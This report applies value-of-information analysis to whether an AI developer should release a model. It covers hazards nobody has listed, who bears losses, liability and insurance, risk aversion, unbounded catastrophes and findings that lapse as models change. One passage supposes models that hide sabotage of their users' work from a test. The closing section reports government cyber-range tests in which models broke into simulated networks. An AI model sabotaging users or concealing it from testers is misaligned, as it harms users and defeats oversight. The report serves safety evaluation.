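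The ceiling can be tiny when a model gives one option a very high probability of being best. In *Methods to Quantify the Importance of Parameters for Model Updating*, Glynn, Griffin and colleagues (2024) use an illustrative model of breast cancer in which one treatment has a 99.5% chance of being the better choice. Britain has almost 25,000 new patients a year, but the EVPI for all of them is only 3.37 years of healthy life, or about £44,000 at the value the study puts on such a year. That would barely pay for one researcher. Glynn and colleagues assume that the model was sound when analysts first used it, and they say that their methods are unlikely to suit one that was not. If the model's structure is wrong, neither the 99.5% nor the £44,000 is a reliable estimate.

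Strong and Oakley (2014), in *When is a model good enough?*, include doubts of this kind in the calculation. They treat a decision model as a chain of steps, each of which calculates an intermediate quantity. Where a step looks doubtful, the analyst adds a discrepancy term for the difference between the step's output and the true value of the quantity. The analyst gives this term a probability distribution, as for any other uncertain input, and uses the corrected quantity in the rest of the calculation.

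An expert can judge the likely error in a single step of a model more easily than the error in its final answer. *Managing Structural Uncertainty in Health Economic Decision Models* (Strong, 2012), the doctoral thesis that developed the method, explains that analysts usually have no observations of total costs and health effects under every option, so they can't check the final answer or use past accuracy to weight rival models. AI developers are in a similar position, since they have no record of catastrophes caused by earlier AI models to check their estimates against.

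The doubtful step in the release decision might be the assumption that safeguards fail independently of the model's abilities. A model with a hazardous ability may be better at getting around safeguards. If the developer sees a 20% chance that its safeguards would fail on 80% of such models instead of 20%, the discrepancy in the failure rate is 60 percentage points with a probability of 20%, and zero otherwise.

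| Discrepancy | Probability | Chance of danger | Best choice | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 5% | Release | $180m |
| 60 points | 20% | 20% | Withhold | $0 |
| Unknown | – | 8% | Release | $48m |

If the developer could learn the true discrepancy before choosing, its expected payoff would be 0.8 × $180m = $144m. That is $96m more than it expects now, so it should pay at most $96m to learn the discrepancy. The ceiling for learning everything has also risen, from $200m to $320m.

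An error equally likely in either direction would have made no difference. If the failure rate were equally likely to be 5% or 35%, the chance of danger would be 1.25% or 8.75%. The developer would release the model in both cases, so it would gain nothing by learning which was true, and the ceiling would stay at $200m. The ceiling therefore depends on whether the calculation is likely to be wrong in a particular direction, and developers have more reason to worry about assumptions that all make the model look safer.

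Strong and Oakley demonstrate the method on a model from the health economics literature. Strong applies it to two cases, a simple decision tree and a more complex Markov model that follows patients between health states. *Managing structural uncertainty in health economic decision models*, an earlier paper by Strong, Oakley and Chilcott (2012), considers a programme to encourage physical activity. An analyst can use the value of learning each discrepancy to decide which part of a model to rebuild first.

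Strong and Oakley interpret the value of learning all the discrepancies as an upper bound on the expected value of improving the model. A better model would still contain errors, so improving it should be worth less than knowing every discrepancy exactly. But they call this interpretation loose. The bound covers only the errors that somebody has written a term for, and the size of each term is usually a rough guess. If the developer in the example had put the chance of a discrepancy at 5% instead of 20%, getting the step right would have been worth only $24m. People who rebuild a model may also notice an extra option or another way for things to go wrong, and the bound does not include the value of finding either.

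### Hazards missing from the list

A discrepancy term is useful only if somebody suspects a particular step. Some hazards will not occur to anyone until they cause harm. Glynn and colleagues point out that the EVPI is an upper bound based on the uncertainty the analyst has described, and the analyst may have missed some. In the extreme case, a developer that had never considered that a model might be dangerous would be certain of its safety and calculate an EVPI of zero.

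Suppose the developer has listed one hazard and puts its chance at 5%. A second hazard, which nobody has thought of, affects a further 10% of such models and would also cost $4bn. The developer calculates a ceiling of $200m and plans to release the model. Somebody who knew about both hazards would put the total chance of danger at 15% and see that releasing loses $260m on average. Telling the developer about the second hazard would be worth $260m, because the developer would then withhold the model. Learning whether this particular model was safe would be worth another $340m. Together, the two pieces of information are worth $600m, three times the developer's ceiling.

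Exploratory testing, in which people probe a model without a fixed list of things to look for, may therefore be worth more than the ceiling suggests. This applies only to a developer that plans to release the model. If the developer already put the chance of danger at 30% and was withholding the model, adding 10 percentage points would not change its decision. Perfect information would then be worth $240m to the developer, less than the $280m it had calculated.

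The division into $260m and $340m follows Quiggin, whose result about the value of awareness appeared earlier in the discussion of new safeguards. Quiggin's basic case has two equally likely states. A decision-maker can prepare entirely for one state, earning 2 if it occurs and nothing otherwise, or choose a compromise that earns something in both. Someone aware of only one state prepares entirely for it and earns 1 on average, while someone who knows which state will occur always earns 2. The total gain is therefore 1, whatever compromises are available.

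The available compromises determine how the gain divides. If the best one pays 1 in each state, becoming aware of the second state adds nothing to the decision-maker's expected earnings, and information is worth the full 1. If the best compromise pays 1.8 in each state, awareness is worth 0.8 and information only 0.2. In general, where state s occurs with probability πₛ and the most that anyone can earn in it is yₛ, the total is:

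Value of awareness + value of information = Σ πₛ(1 − πₛ)yₛ

The result needs several assumptions. The decision-maker cares only about average payoffs and can choose any mix of the available plans. At first, they are aware of only one state, and the chance that they are aware of a given state equals the chance that it occurs. They then become aware of every state and go from having no information about which one is true to knowing it. The total is constant only across sets of options that have the same best payoff in each state.

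Some of these assumptions fit AI badly. Developers may overlook a quite likely hazard because no earlier model had it, and they usually discover hazards one at a time. In the release decision, an overlooked state can also cost $4bn, whereas the worst outcome in Quiggin's basic case is earning nothing. But the same trade-off between the value of awareness and the value of information appears. If a developer that had never considered danger learned that there was a 5% chance of it, it would still release the model, so awareness would be worth nothing and information $200m. If it also had the filter that allows a restricted release, it would now use the filter, so awareness would be worth $95m and information $105m.

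Nobody can calculate such a total, or use it as a ceiling, without already knowing about the missing hazard. A developer could instead add a row for "some danger that we have not imagined". *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) gives this idea a formal basis by modelling decision-makers who expect to learn things that they can't now imagine. The developer would still have to choose a probability. If the unimagined danger would also cost $4bn, a guess of 0.5% raises the ceiling to $220m and a guess of 3% raises it to $320m. The record of AI forecasts suggests that the guess should not be zero, but offers little help in choosing a figure.

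Unawareness can also make information harmful. Galanis (2015), in *The value of information under unawareness*, proves this for a single decision-maker who has correct probabilities for every event they are aware of and clearly understands the available actions and payoffs. What this person is aware of varies, and the variation is itself informative about the world. They misinterpret that information, treating it asymmetrically, and can make worse choices than they would have without it.

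Safety testing might go wrong in a similar way. Suppose that 20% of models like the developer's would sabotage their users' work, so the developer plans to withhold the model. A test detects only the clumsiest quarter of the models that would do this. The developer considers how a model might hide sabotage only when the test finds some, and so takes a clean result as proof of safety.

Out of every 100 models, it then releases 95, of which 80 earn $400m each and 15 lose $4bn each. The average loss is $280m per model tested, compared with zero without the test. A developer that allowed for skilful sabotage would see that a model with a clean result still has a 16% chance of being dangerous. It would withhold the model as planned, and the test would cause no loss.

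Galanis's and Quiggin's results are consistent, because Quiggin's decision-maker becomes aware of everything, while the one in Galanis's model remains partly unaware. The upper bound still holds, since a harmful test is worth less than the ceiling. But the harm undermines the earlier argument that a free test can never have a negative value. That argument assumed that the developer could ignore a useless result, and this developer doesn't realise that the result is useless.

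## Whose losses are counted and how catastrophes are priced

The ceiling depends on the payoffs as well as the probabilities. So far, this report has treated the $4bn loss in the release decision as a single sum, regardless of who bears it. If criminals used the model to shut down hospitals, most of the loss would fall on patients and taxpayers. The developer would bear only the losses from lawsuits, regulatory action and departing customers.

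*Optimal sample size determinations from an industry perspective* (2008) applies value-of-information theory to a drug company planning a trial. It values the data by how much they raise the company's expected profit, mainly through a better chance of regulatory approval. Patients' health therefore counts only as far as it affects approval and sales, whereas a public health payer would count the health of every patient.

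### The developer's ceiling and society's

Suppose the developer would bear a tenth of the loss, or $400m, and other people would bear the rest. For simplicity, suppose also that nobody else gains from a safe release.

| | Developer | Society, including the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the model is dangerous | $400m | $4,000m |
| Expected value of releasing | $360m | $180m |
| EVPI | $20m | $200m |
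| Chance of danger above which withholding is better | 50% | 1 in 11 |
| Value of the 80% test described earlier | $0 | $122m |

The developer's ceiling is 0.05 × $400m = $20m, while society's is still $200m. A $50m programme that revealed the truth would therefore be well worth its cost to society but not to the developer.

The gap is even wider for the real test. A flagged model has a 30% chance of being dangerous, which is far too high for society. But a developer that stands to lose only $400m expects to make about $160m by releasing a flagged model, so it would ignore the flag. The test has no value to a developer unless the developer bears more than about 24% of the loss.

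Society's ceiling can also be too low if the developer makes the decision. If the chance of danger were 30%, society's EVPI would be $280m, assuming society would otherwise withhold the model. But this developer would release it. If nobody could stop the release, telling the developer whether the model is dangerous would be worth 0.3 × $4,000m = $1.2bn to society. A ban would secure $920m of that without any research.

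Counting more people's gains and losses does not always raise the ceiling. *Value of information analysis of an early intervention for subthreshold panic disorder* (Ophuis, Lokkerbol and colleagues, 2018) evaluated an eight-week Dutch course for people with mild panic symptoms. When the analysis counted only health and healthcare costs, the course was barely worth its price, with a 61% chance of being the better choice, and the population EVPI was €129.7m. When the value of people's work was added, the course saved money overall, its chance of being the better choice rose to 93%, and the population EVPI fell to €29.5m.

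The same could happen in the release decision. If customers would gain $1bn even from a dangerous model, society's net loss would be $3bn and its ceiling on research spending would fall to $150m.

### Why the developer's share may be small

A company's shareholders can lose what they have invested but usually no more. If a company with $400m in assets causes $4bn of harm, its victims cannot collect the other $3.6bn. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists this among the distortions that lead companies to take too little care.

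A $4bn loss would probably not bankrupt one of the largest AI developers. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic agreed to a $1.5bn copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully cover. In the filing, Anthropic also warns that a catastrophic incident could exceed insurers' capacity. Limited liability protects such a company mainly in much larger disasters, but the company may still avoid paying for most of a $4bn loss if the harm is spread over millions of people or if nobody can prove which model caused it.

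The gap also arises because findings help other developers. Suppose five companies have trained similar models by the same method, and either all five models are dangerous or none is. If each company faces the same payoffs, learning the truth is worth $200m × 5 = $1bn to society. The company that pays for the research would gain at most $200m of this, even if it were liable for all the harm its own model caused, and only $20m if it were liable for a tenth. Trout argues that such spillovers, together with high upfront costs, lead the industry to do too little safety research.

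### What liability, insurance and public money would change

Making the developer pay for all the harm would raise its ceiling from $20m to $200m. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, showed that strict liability, which makes injurers pay whether or not they were careless, can give them the socially right incentive to investigate a risk. This works only if injurers can pay, and it doesn't reward them for findings that help competitors.

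Full liability can also make a developer too cautious if customers receive much of the benefit. Suppose a safe release would be worth $600m to customers on top of the developer's $400m. If the model had a 15% chance of being dangerous, releasing it would be worth $250m to society on average, but a fully liable developer would expect to lose $260m, so it would withhold the model.

Insurance could make up for a developer's limited assets, but its effect on research depends on how the insurer sets the premium. Suppose a policy covers the full $4bn, so a dangerous release leaves the developer with neither a gain nor a loss. At a 5% chance of danger, a fair premium would be $200m. Once the developer has paid a fixed premium, it has no financial reason to find out whether the model is dangerous, so its EVPI is zero. But if the insurer sets the premium after seeing the evidence, proof of safety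 saves the developer $200m, while proof of danger makes insurance so expensive that the developer withholds the model. The developer's EVPI is then $200m, the same as society's.

A developer with only $400m to lose would not buy this policy voluntarily, because the $200m premium would replace an expected loss of $20m. Trout accordingly proposes a legal requirement, limited to catastrophic risks, that encourages a single specialised insurer. Ideally this would be a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. A mutual might also help with spillovers, because every member would share the cost of any other member's disaster and so have a reason to fund research that protected them all. (Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though it did not fund the article.)

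It is unclear whether insurers can do this. Trout acknowledges that insurers in other industries have sometimes set premiums too low to win customers, or encouraged customers to tick boxes instead of reducing risk. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, describes insurers as pulling back from AI and proposes four policies to build an American market. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) uses the example of nuclear power, where international agreements make the reactor's operator liable without proof of fault. Those agreements imply that private insurance alone cannot cover the largest accidents. The paper also warns of disputes over what would count as an insurable "AI incident".

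A government could instead pay for the research, which makes the most sense when many developers would use the results. In the example with five companies, it could justify spending up to $1bn to learn the truth. But public funding does not change what a developer stands to lose. If the government gave the 80% test to a developer that bore a tenth of the loss, the developer would still release flagged models and the money would be wasted.

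Public funding of imperfect tests therefore needs either more liability or a rule against releasing models that fail. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) treats regulation and corrective taxes as alternatives to liability for controlling harmful activities. If a rule let the developer release only models that passed the 80% test, the test would be worth $338m to the developer, which would earn nothing without it. Drug companies run trials partly for this reason. However, the test is worth only $122m to society, so a regulator that demanded a $250m version would make the developer overspend.

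### How caution changes the ceiling

So far the developer has judged its options by their average payoffs, treating a 5% chance of losing $4bn as no worse than a certain loss of $200m. Many people would pay extra to avoid such a gamble, and economists call them risk-averse. A common way to represent this is exponential utility, which gives a payoff of x the value:

u(x) = −e^(−x/R)

R is the decision-maker's risk tolerance, and a smaller R means more caution. A developer with a tolerance of $2bn would be roughly indifferent between accepting and refusing a coin toss that would either gain it $2bn or cost it $1bn.

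The certain equivalent of a gamble is the guaranteed sum that the decision-maker considers equally good. For releasing the model now, with amounts in millions of dollars and the developer bearing the full $4bn, it is:

−R × ln(0.95 × e^(−400/R) + 0.05 × e^(4000/R))

With a risk tolerance of $2bn, the bracketed term is 1.147 and the certain equivalent of release is −$275m. The developer would therefore withhold the model, even though releasing it gains $180m on average.

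Now suppose it can pay a fee, F, to learn the truth first. It has a 95% chance of ending up with $400m minus the fee and a 5% chance of losing only the fee. The largest fee it would accept makes this prospect exactly as good as withholding without information, which pays zero:

0.95 × e^(−(400 − F)/R) + 0.05 × e^(F/R) = 1

F = −R × ln(0.95 × e^(−400/R) + 0.05)

F is −2,000 × ln(0.828), or about $378m, with a tolerance of $2bn, and −100 × ln(0.0674), or about $270m, with a tolerance of $100m. For developers that would release without information, F is the certain equivalent with free information minus the certain equivalent of releasing. Bickel (2008) explains in *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem* that exponential utility makes this subtraction valid.

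| Risk tolerance | Choice without information | Most the developer would pay for perfect information |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (judges by averages) | Release | $200m |
| $10bn | Release | $252m |
| $3.7bn | Either | $379m |
| $2bn | Withhold | $378m |
| $100m | Withhold | $270m |

The value of information rises as a developer becomes more cautious, then falls. While the developer still plans to release the model, greater caution makes it willing to pay more to learn whether the model is dangerous. Once it plans to withhold the model, information can only give it a chance of earning $400m, and there is a 5% chance that it pays the fee for nothing. A more cautious developer is more averse to the risk of wasting the fee, so it will pay less.

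In *Effects of Risk Aversion on the Value of Information*, Abbas, Bakır and colleagues (2013) prove that this pattern holds generally for decisions about whether to accept an uncertain investment. Among people who would accept it without information, the more risk-averse will pay more for perfect information, and among those who would reject it, the more risk-averse will pay less. *The Effect of Risk Aversion on the Expected Value of Perfect Information* had already shown that, for projects that don't make money on average, a risk-averse person never pays more than someone who considers only average outcomes. At a 30% chance of danger, for example, a developer with a $2bn risk tolerance would pay $271m, slightly below the $280m ceiling based on averages.

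The peak comes where the developer is indifferent between releasing and withholding. *The Value of Information and Intensity of Preference* finds that information, measured in utility, is worth most at such points and less as preference for one option strengthens. This is also why the ceiling peaked at a 1 in 11 chance of danger.

Hilton found that attributes of the decision-maker also have no consistent effect on the value of information, so no simpler rule links caution to that value. In an example from Bickel, caution raises it. An oil company with a risk tolerance of $100m is considering a well worth $10m on average, with a standard deviation of $20m. Perfect information about the well is worth $4.90m to this company, but would be worth $3.96m to one that went by averages.

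Caution can raise the value of a real test or eliminate it. The 80% test is worth $122m to a developer that goes by averages and about $191m to one with a $2bn tolerance. It is worth nothing to a developer with a $100m tolerance, even though that developer's ceiling is $270m, because a model that passes still has a 1.2% chance of being dangerous and the developer will not accept that risk.

Trout treats companies as typically risk-neutral, which is reasonable when shareholders can spread their money over many companies. Nobody can spread the risk of a global catastrophe, so a government may have good reason to be more cautious than the companies it regulates.

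### Putting a price on lives

If a release could kill people, the analyst has to put a dollar value on their deaths to include them in the net benefit. At the $10m per life that Jones uses, the $4bn loss in the example corresponds to 400 deaths. Jones points out that a $10m value implies a willingness to pay $100,000 per person to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than America's annual output per person.

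The value of reducing a catastrophic risk depends greatly on whose lives the analyst counts. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* presents a self-described rough calculation that uses forecasts from a 2022 tournament and values each life at $7m, the American rate. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 0.73% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2050. A 1% relative reduction in that chance would be worth $8.4bn if only Americans are counted and $217bn if everyone is counted at the American rate.

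*Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017) avoids pricing lives when it applies the EVPI to global catastrophic risks, which are events that could seriously harm or destroy human civilisation. Published estimates of the value of preventing one range from $10bn to infinity, partly because definitions of such a catastrophe differ. Barrett doubts that the usual price of a life is appropriate at this scale, and adds that nobody knows how much damage would make a civilisation collapse.

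Barrett instead measures each protective measure by its cost-effectiveness, the reduction in the annual probability of catastrophe per dollar:

Cost-effectiveness of measure i = (p₀ − pᵢ) / cᵢ

Here p₀ is the probability of catastrophe if nobody does anything new, pᵢ is the probability with the measure in place, and cᵢ is the measure's cost. If every catastrophe is assumed to be equally bad, the size of the loss does not affect which measure is best, so nobody has to estimate it.

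Research is then worth whatever could be added to the cost of the best measure after the research before it became no more cost-effective than the best measure before it. This gives:

Value of perfect information = E{c_before × (reduction after / reduction before) − c_after}

For example, suppose the best measure known today costs $10bn and lowers the annual probability of catastrophe by one in a million. Research then reveals another that costs $15bn and lowers it by two in a million. At today's rate, the larger reduction is worth $20bn, so the research is worth $5bn.

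Barrett's example compares two measures against three hazards. One is a $7.5bn system for tracking and redirecting asteroids. The other is a $1.8tn stockpile of a year's food for seven billion people, at about $0.70 per person per day.

| Hazard | Assumed annual chance of catastrophe | Risk removed by asteroid system | Risk removed by food stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible asteroids | About 1 in 2 million | 10% to 90% | 10% to 90% |
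| Dark comets, which telescopes can easily miss | Zero to about 1 in 75,000 | None | 10% to 90% |
| Nuclear war | Zero to 1 in 1,000, most likely 1 in 10,000 | None | 10% to 90% |

Barrett also allows the asteroid and comet figures to be half or twice as large. When the analysis includes nuclear war, the stockpile is better value on average and has an 80% chance of being the most cost-effective measure. Perfect information is then worth $2bn. Without nuclear war, the asteroid system is almost certainly better value, and perfect information is worth $400m.

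Barrett presents the example only as an illustration, with "very simple, notional models" that leave out later asteroid surveys and every other hazard, so neither figure is a recommended research budget. The $400m may also be unstable, because the stockpile was the better buy in only about ten of the 10,000 draws (0.1%), and those few draws could account for much of the value. Adding nuclear war multiplied the ceiling by five, which shows how much a ceiling can depend on which hazards an analyst includes.

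The method is less suited to the release decision, because it compares ways of reducing a risk but does not weigh the risk against profit. Withholding the model gives up $380m on average to remove a 5% chance of disaster, or $76m per percentage point. Somebody still has to judge how bad the disaster would be to decide whether that is a good price.

### Losses without a limit

Barrett cites the economist Martin Weitzman's 2009 paper on catastrophic climate change as a source for the infinite estimate. An average loss can be infinite even if every possible loss is finite. If a loss ten times as large is always a tenth as likely, each tenfold step adds the same amount to the average. If there is also no largest possible loss, these additions never stop and the average is infinite.

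This need not make the ceiling infinite. In the release decision, withholding always pays zero, so a developer facing an enormous loss would withhold the model. With perfect information, it could instead release the model in the 95% of cases where release is safe and earn $400m, an expected gain of $380m. The ceiling therefore stays at $380m for any loss above $7.6bn.

The ceiling can become infinite if every option might lead to catastrophe. Suppose withholding the model has a 1% chance of leading to disaster, for example because defenders need it to stop an attack already under way. Releasing it still has a 5% chance of leading to a disaster of the same size.

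| Size of the loss | Ceiling if withholding is safe | Ceiling if withholding may also be disastrous |
|---|---|---|
| $4bn | $200m | $200m |
| $100bn | $380m | $1.4bn |
| $10tn | $380m | $100bn |
| Unlimited | $380m | Unlimited |

In the last column, the ceiling for very large losses is about 1% of the loss. If the loss is unlimited, the ceiling no longer limits research spending. If some of these catastrophes would happen whatever the developer did, the usual formula would subtract one infinite loss from another, which is undefined. The regret formula avoids this if the analyst assigns zero regret to states where no choice would help.

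An analyst can restore a finite ceiling by truncating the losses, treating every loss above some cap as equal to the cap. The main argument for this is that a society cannot spend more than it has, so an unlimited ceiling does not help it choose between research and other ways of saving lives. Without a cap, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of an unlimited loss would outweigh every ordinary consideration, and the analysis would depend entirely on the scenarios people understand least.

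The argument against truncation is that the cap determines the answer. Raising it from $10tn to $100tn raises the ceiling in the last column from about $100bn to about $1tn, and no evidence about the model can show which cap is right. Truncation also counts the deaths of everyone alive as no worse than some smaller disaster, which seems hard to defend when the research is meant to prevent the worst outcomes. Developers also have an interest in choosing a low cap. Limited liability already caps their losses, and capping this developer's loss at $400m cut its ceiling to $20m.

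One natural cap is the value of everyone now alive. Eight billion people at $10m each come to $80,000tn, and 1% of that is $800tn, several times what the world produces in a year. This cap is finite but too high to rule out any spending proposal. A cap based on what society could pay would be more useful, though it would measure the budget instead of the harm.

An analyst should check whether at least one option is safe before arguing about caps. If withholding the model avoids the catastrophe, any cap above $7.6bn gives the same $380m ceiling. If it doesn't, the analyst should calculate the ceiling under several caps and see whether any of them would rule out the proposed research. A $150m programme would pass under every cap in the table.

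## Models that change after they are tested

Every calculation so far has treated "safe" and "dangerous" as permanent facts about a model. This is roughly right for a drug, because a pill made next year should have the same effect as one made today. But developers fine-tune language models (train them further on new examples), connect them to new tools and eventually replace them. Attackers also keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that breaks the strongest AI defences. In October it reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard but might not survive fine-tuning.

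### What the clairvoyant would reveal

The clairvoyant can't always be correct if the developer asks about an event that depends on what the developer does with the answer. For example, if the developer asks whether the model will cause a disaster, and withholds the model because the clairvoyant says yes, then no disaster happens and the answer was wrong.

Shachter and Heckerman call an uncertain quantity unresponsive to a decision if the decision does not affect its value. In one of their examples, a patient's genotype is unresponsive to the treatment a doctor assigns, so the doctor could learn it before choosing a treatment. The doctor could not learn in advance whether the patient recovers, because that depends on the treatment.

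The same two researchers applied this to the value of information in an earlier paper, *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (Heckerman and Shachter, 1994). They explain that nobody can compute the value of information for a quantity that the decision affects. Their remedy is Howard canonical form, the method that earlier let the developer list its safeguards in advance. It turns each affected quantity into a fixed function of the decision and of something the decision does not affect.

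For the patient, that something is a list of what would happen under each possible treatment, which Shachter and Heckerman call a mapping variable. The doctor's choice determines which entry comes true, but it doesn't change the list. For the developer, the list describes how the model would behave under each possible release, update and use. Some entries will never come true, such as how a withheld model would have behaved if released. *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* shows that diagrams can handle such counterfactual questions only if they are in canonical form.

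Suppose the developer can release the model with or without tools that let it act on the internet. The gain from a safe release is $400m without the tools and $600m with them, but the tools make some otherwise safe models dangerous.

| | Safe either way (90%) | Dangerous only with tools (5%) | Dangerous either way (5%) | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release without tools | +$400m | +$400m | −$4,000m | $180m |
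| Release with tools | +$600m | −$4,000m | −$4,000m | $140m |
| Withhold | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Learn the whole list, then choose | +$600m (tools) | +$400m (no tools) | $0 (withhold) | $560m |

The EVPI is $560m − $180m = $380m. The original proof applies again, because each model belongs in one column whatever the developer does with it. But the clairvoyant's answer is worth $380m only if it covers the version with tools, which the developer may not have built yet. An answer about the model without tools is worth only $200m. If the developer took "safe" to cover both versions and connected the tools, that answer would be worth $160m, because some of the models would be dangerous with them.

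The list is short for two versions, but ten yes-or-no choices about tools, memory, internet access and so on would produce 1,024. The clairvoyant would have to judge every one, including how it would withstand attacks that nobody has invented yet. The repaired ceiling is valid, but it is the value of information that no testing programme could come close to providing.

The developer doesn't need all of this information at once. It can ask about the model without tools now and, if the answer is "safe", ask about the tools later. The first answer is worth $200m and the second adds $180m, so together they are worth as much as the whole list. If the first answer is "dangerous", the developer doesn't have to pay for the second.

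Millner and Heyen (2017), in *Valuing predictability*, give some support for buying information in stages. They model someone who adapts to changing conditions, receives updated forecasts in every period, and pays disproportionately more for large adjustments than for small ones. Even when adjusting is expensive, the most valuable forecasts often look only one or two periods ahead, because later forecasts will correct the longer-range ones. They apply the model to 45 years of Atlantic hurricane forecasting. Long-range forecasts improved the most, but for many users most of the gain in value came from the smaller improvements at short and medium range.

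This favours testing each version shortly before its release over trying to predict how every later version will behave. But Millner and Heyen's decision-maker can always change course, at some loss. A developer can't withdraw a model's weights once it has published them, so it has more reason to investigate distant updates and uses beforehand.

### How long a finding stays useful

The population EVPI adds up the value of a finding over every decision it will inform, so the analyst has to choose a time horizon. The British study of anti-clotting drugs used ten years and the Dutch study of young offenders used five. In *The Half-Life of Truth*, Philips, Claxton and Palmer (2008) call such choices seemingly arbitrary and treat the horizon as a stand-in for future changes in technologies, prices and evidence. A fixed horizon represents a sudden change, such as a price shock, that makes the finding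 useless, while an infinite horizon implies that nothing ever changes.

Philips and colleagues propose modelling future changes directly, which they admit is technically difficult, and try this on a simplified example. The value of information about the decision as a whole may rise or fall over time, but the value of learning the inputs that current research can measure tends to fall. Something similar probably happens in AI. If the next model is more capable, the stakes of releasing it may be higher, which makes it more valuable to know whether it is safe, but last year's test results may be less relevant to it.

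For drugs, there is some evidence about how long the horizon should be. *Historical Lifetimes of Drugs in England*, by Hoyle, fitted a statistical curve to the lifetimes of 455 drugs launched between 1981 and 2007. The mean lifetime was 57 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 39 to 79, and the median was 46. The mean is an extrapolation, because no drug in the sample could yet be 57 years old. With lifetimes this long, and under certain assumptions, the population EVPI is 21 times the value for a single year. The five-year horizon in the Dutch study gave a multiple of 4.6. If those programmes lasted as long as drugs do, their population EVPI would be about €800m instead of €176m.

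AI models last a much shorter time. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and a similar page from OpenAI list the dates when the companies stop serving older models to software developers. The starting dates in this table come from the models' names and may differ slightly from their release dates.

| Model | Date in its name | Shutdown date | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 months |
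| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | January 2027 | 29 months |

The mean drug lifetime is about fifty times that of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Successors also come out long before a model is retired. Anthropic promises to keep five versions of Claude Opus until dates between February and September 2027. Those dates each appear to be one year after the version's release, which would mean Anthropic has been releasing a new Opus about every two months.

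A shutdown date is only a rough guide to how long a finding stays useful. A finding may still apply to a similar successor, or it may fail long before the shutdown because somebody discovers a new attack. Copies of an open-weight model can also stay in use indefinitely, so a finding about such a model may matter for years.

### A finding that decays

Suppose the developer will make six releases over the next year, each with $200m at stake. If a finding about the first model holds for all six, it is worth 6 × $200m = $1.2bn. If its chance of still holding halves at each release, it is worth:

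$200m × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32) ≈ $394m

More generally, if q is the chance that a finding that holds for one model also holds for the next, the total is $200m × (1 + q + q² + q³ + q⁴ + q⁵).

| Chance of surviving each new release | Value over six releases |
|---|---|
| 100% | $1,200m |
| 90% | $937m |
| 50% | $394m |
| 10% | $222m |
| 0% | $200m |

If the chance halves with each release, the total would not exceed $400m, however many releases followed. The multiple is 2, compared with 21 for a drug, so a developer that used a health economist's time horizon would set its spending ceiling about ten times too high.

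These totals assume that the developer notices when a finding is out of date and goes back to deciding without it. Failing to notice costs little in the release decision. An out-of-date finding of "safe" changes nothing, because the developer would have released the new model anyway. An out-of-date finding of "dangerous" makes the developer withhold a model worth $180m on average, but the clairvoyant says "dangerous" only 5% of the time, so the average cost is $9m per release.

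The cost is far higher for a developer that thinks each model has a 30% chance of being dangerous and would withhold it without further evidence. This developer gains $280m per release from perfect information, but if it relies on an out-of-date finding of "safe", it releases a new model that loses $920m on average. If the chance that the finding still holds halves at each release, the finding is worth $551m over six releases, provided the developer notices when it lapses. If the developer never notices, it would end up about $2bn worse off than if it had known nothing.

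### Network attacks that newer models can carry out

The 50% chance that a finding survives each release is invented. Some real findings have lapsed at the next release, including several from AISI's tests of whether models can attack computer networks. In these tests, AISI builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, and instructs a model to break into them.

One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to finish the range, in three of ten attempts. The model failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial control system. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer checkpoint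 (saved version) of the same model then finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The finding that Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower no longer held, even though the model's name had not changed.

In April, AISI warned that it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. It then built harder ranges, and the hardest so far is Zero Energy. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to test whether a model could find its own way into a network where nobody had planted one. AISI announced the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), and Constantin (2026) gives further details in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

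| OpenAI model | Successful runs, out of those completed | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The finding that GPT-5.6 Sol could not break into the test network was correct, but a developer could infer almost nothing from it about GPT-6 Astra. AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results show what the models can do, not what the public versions would do for a user. Constantin also reports that a misconfiguration in the test gave the models some extra access at the start.

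Scoring a range only as solved or unsolved can make progress look more sudden than it is. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that also tests models' hacking abilities, compares the same two generations on tasks graded by difficulty. The success rate rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category. These gains are large, but Irregular's results for GPT-5.6 Sol would at least have shown a developer that the model sometimes succeeded at hard tasks.

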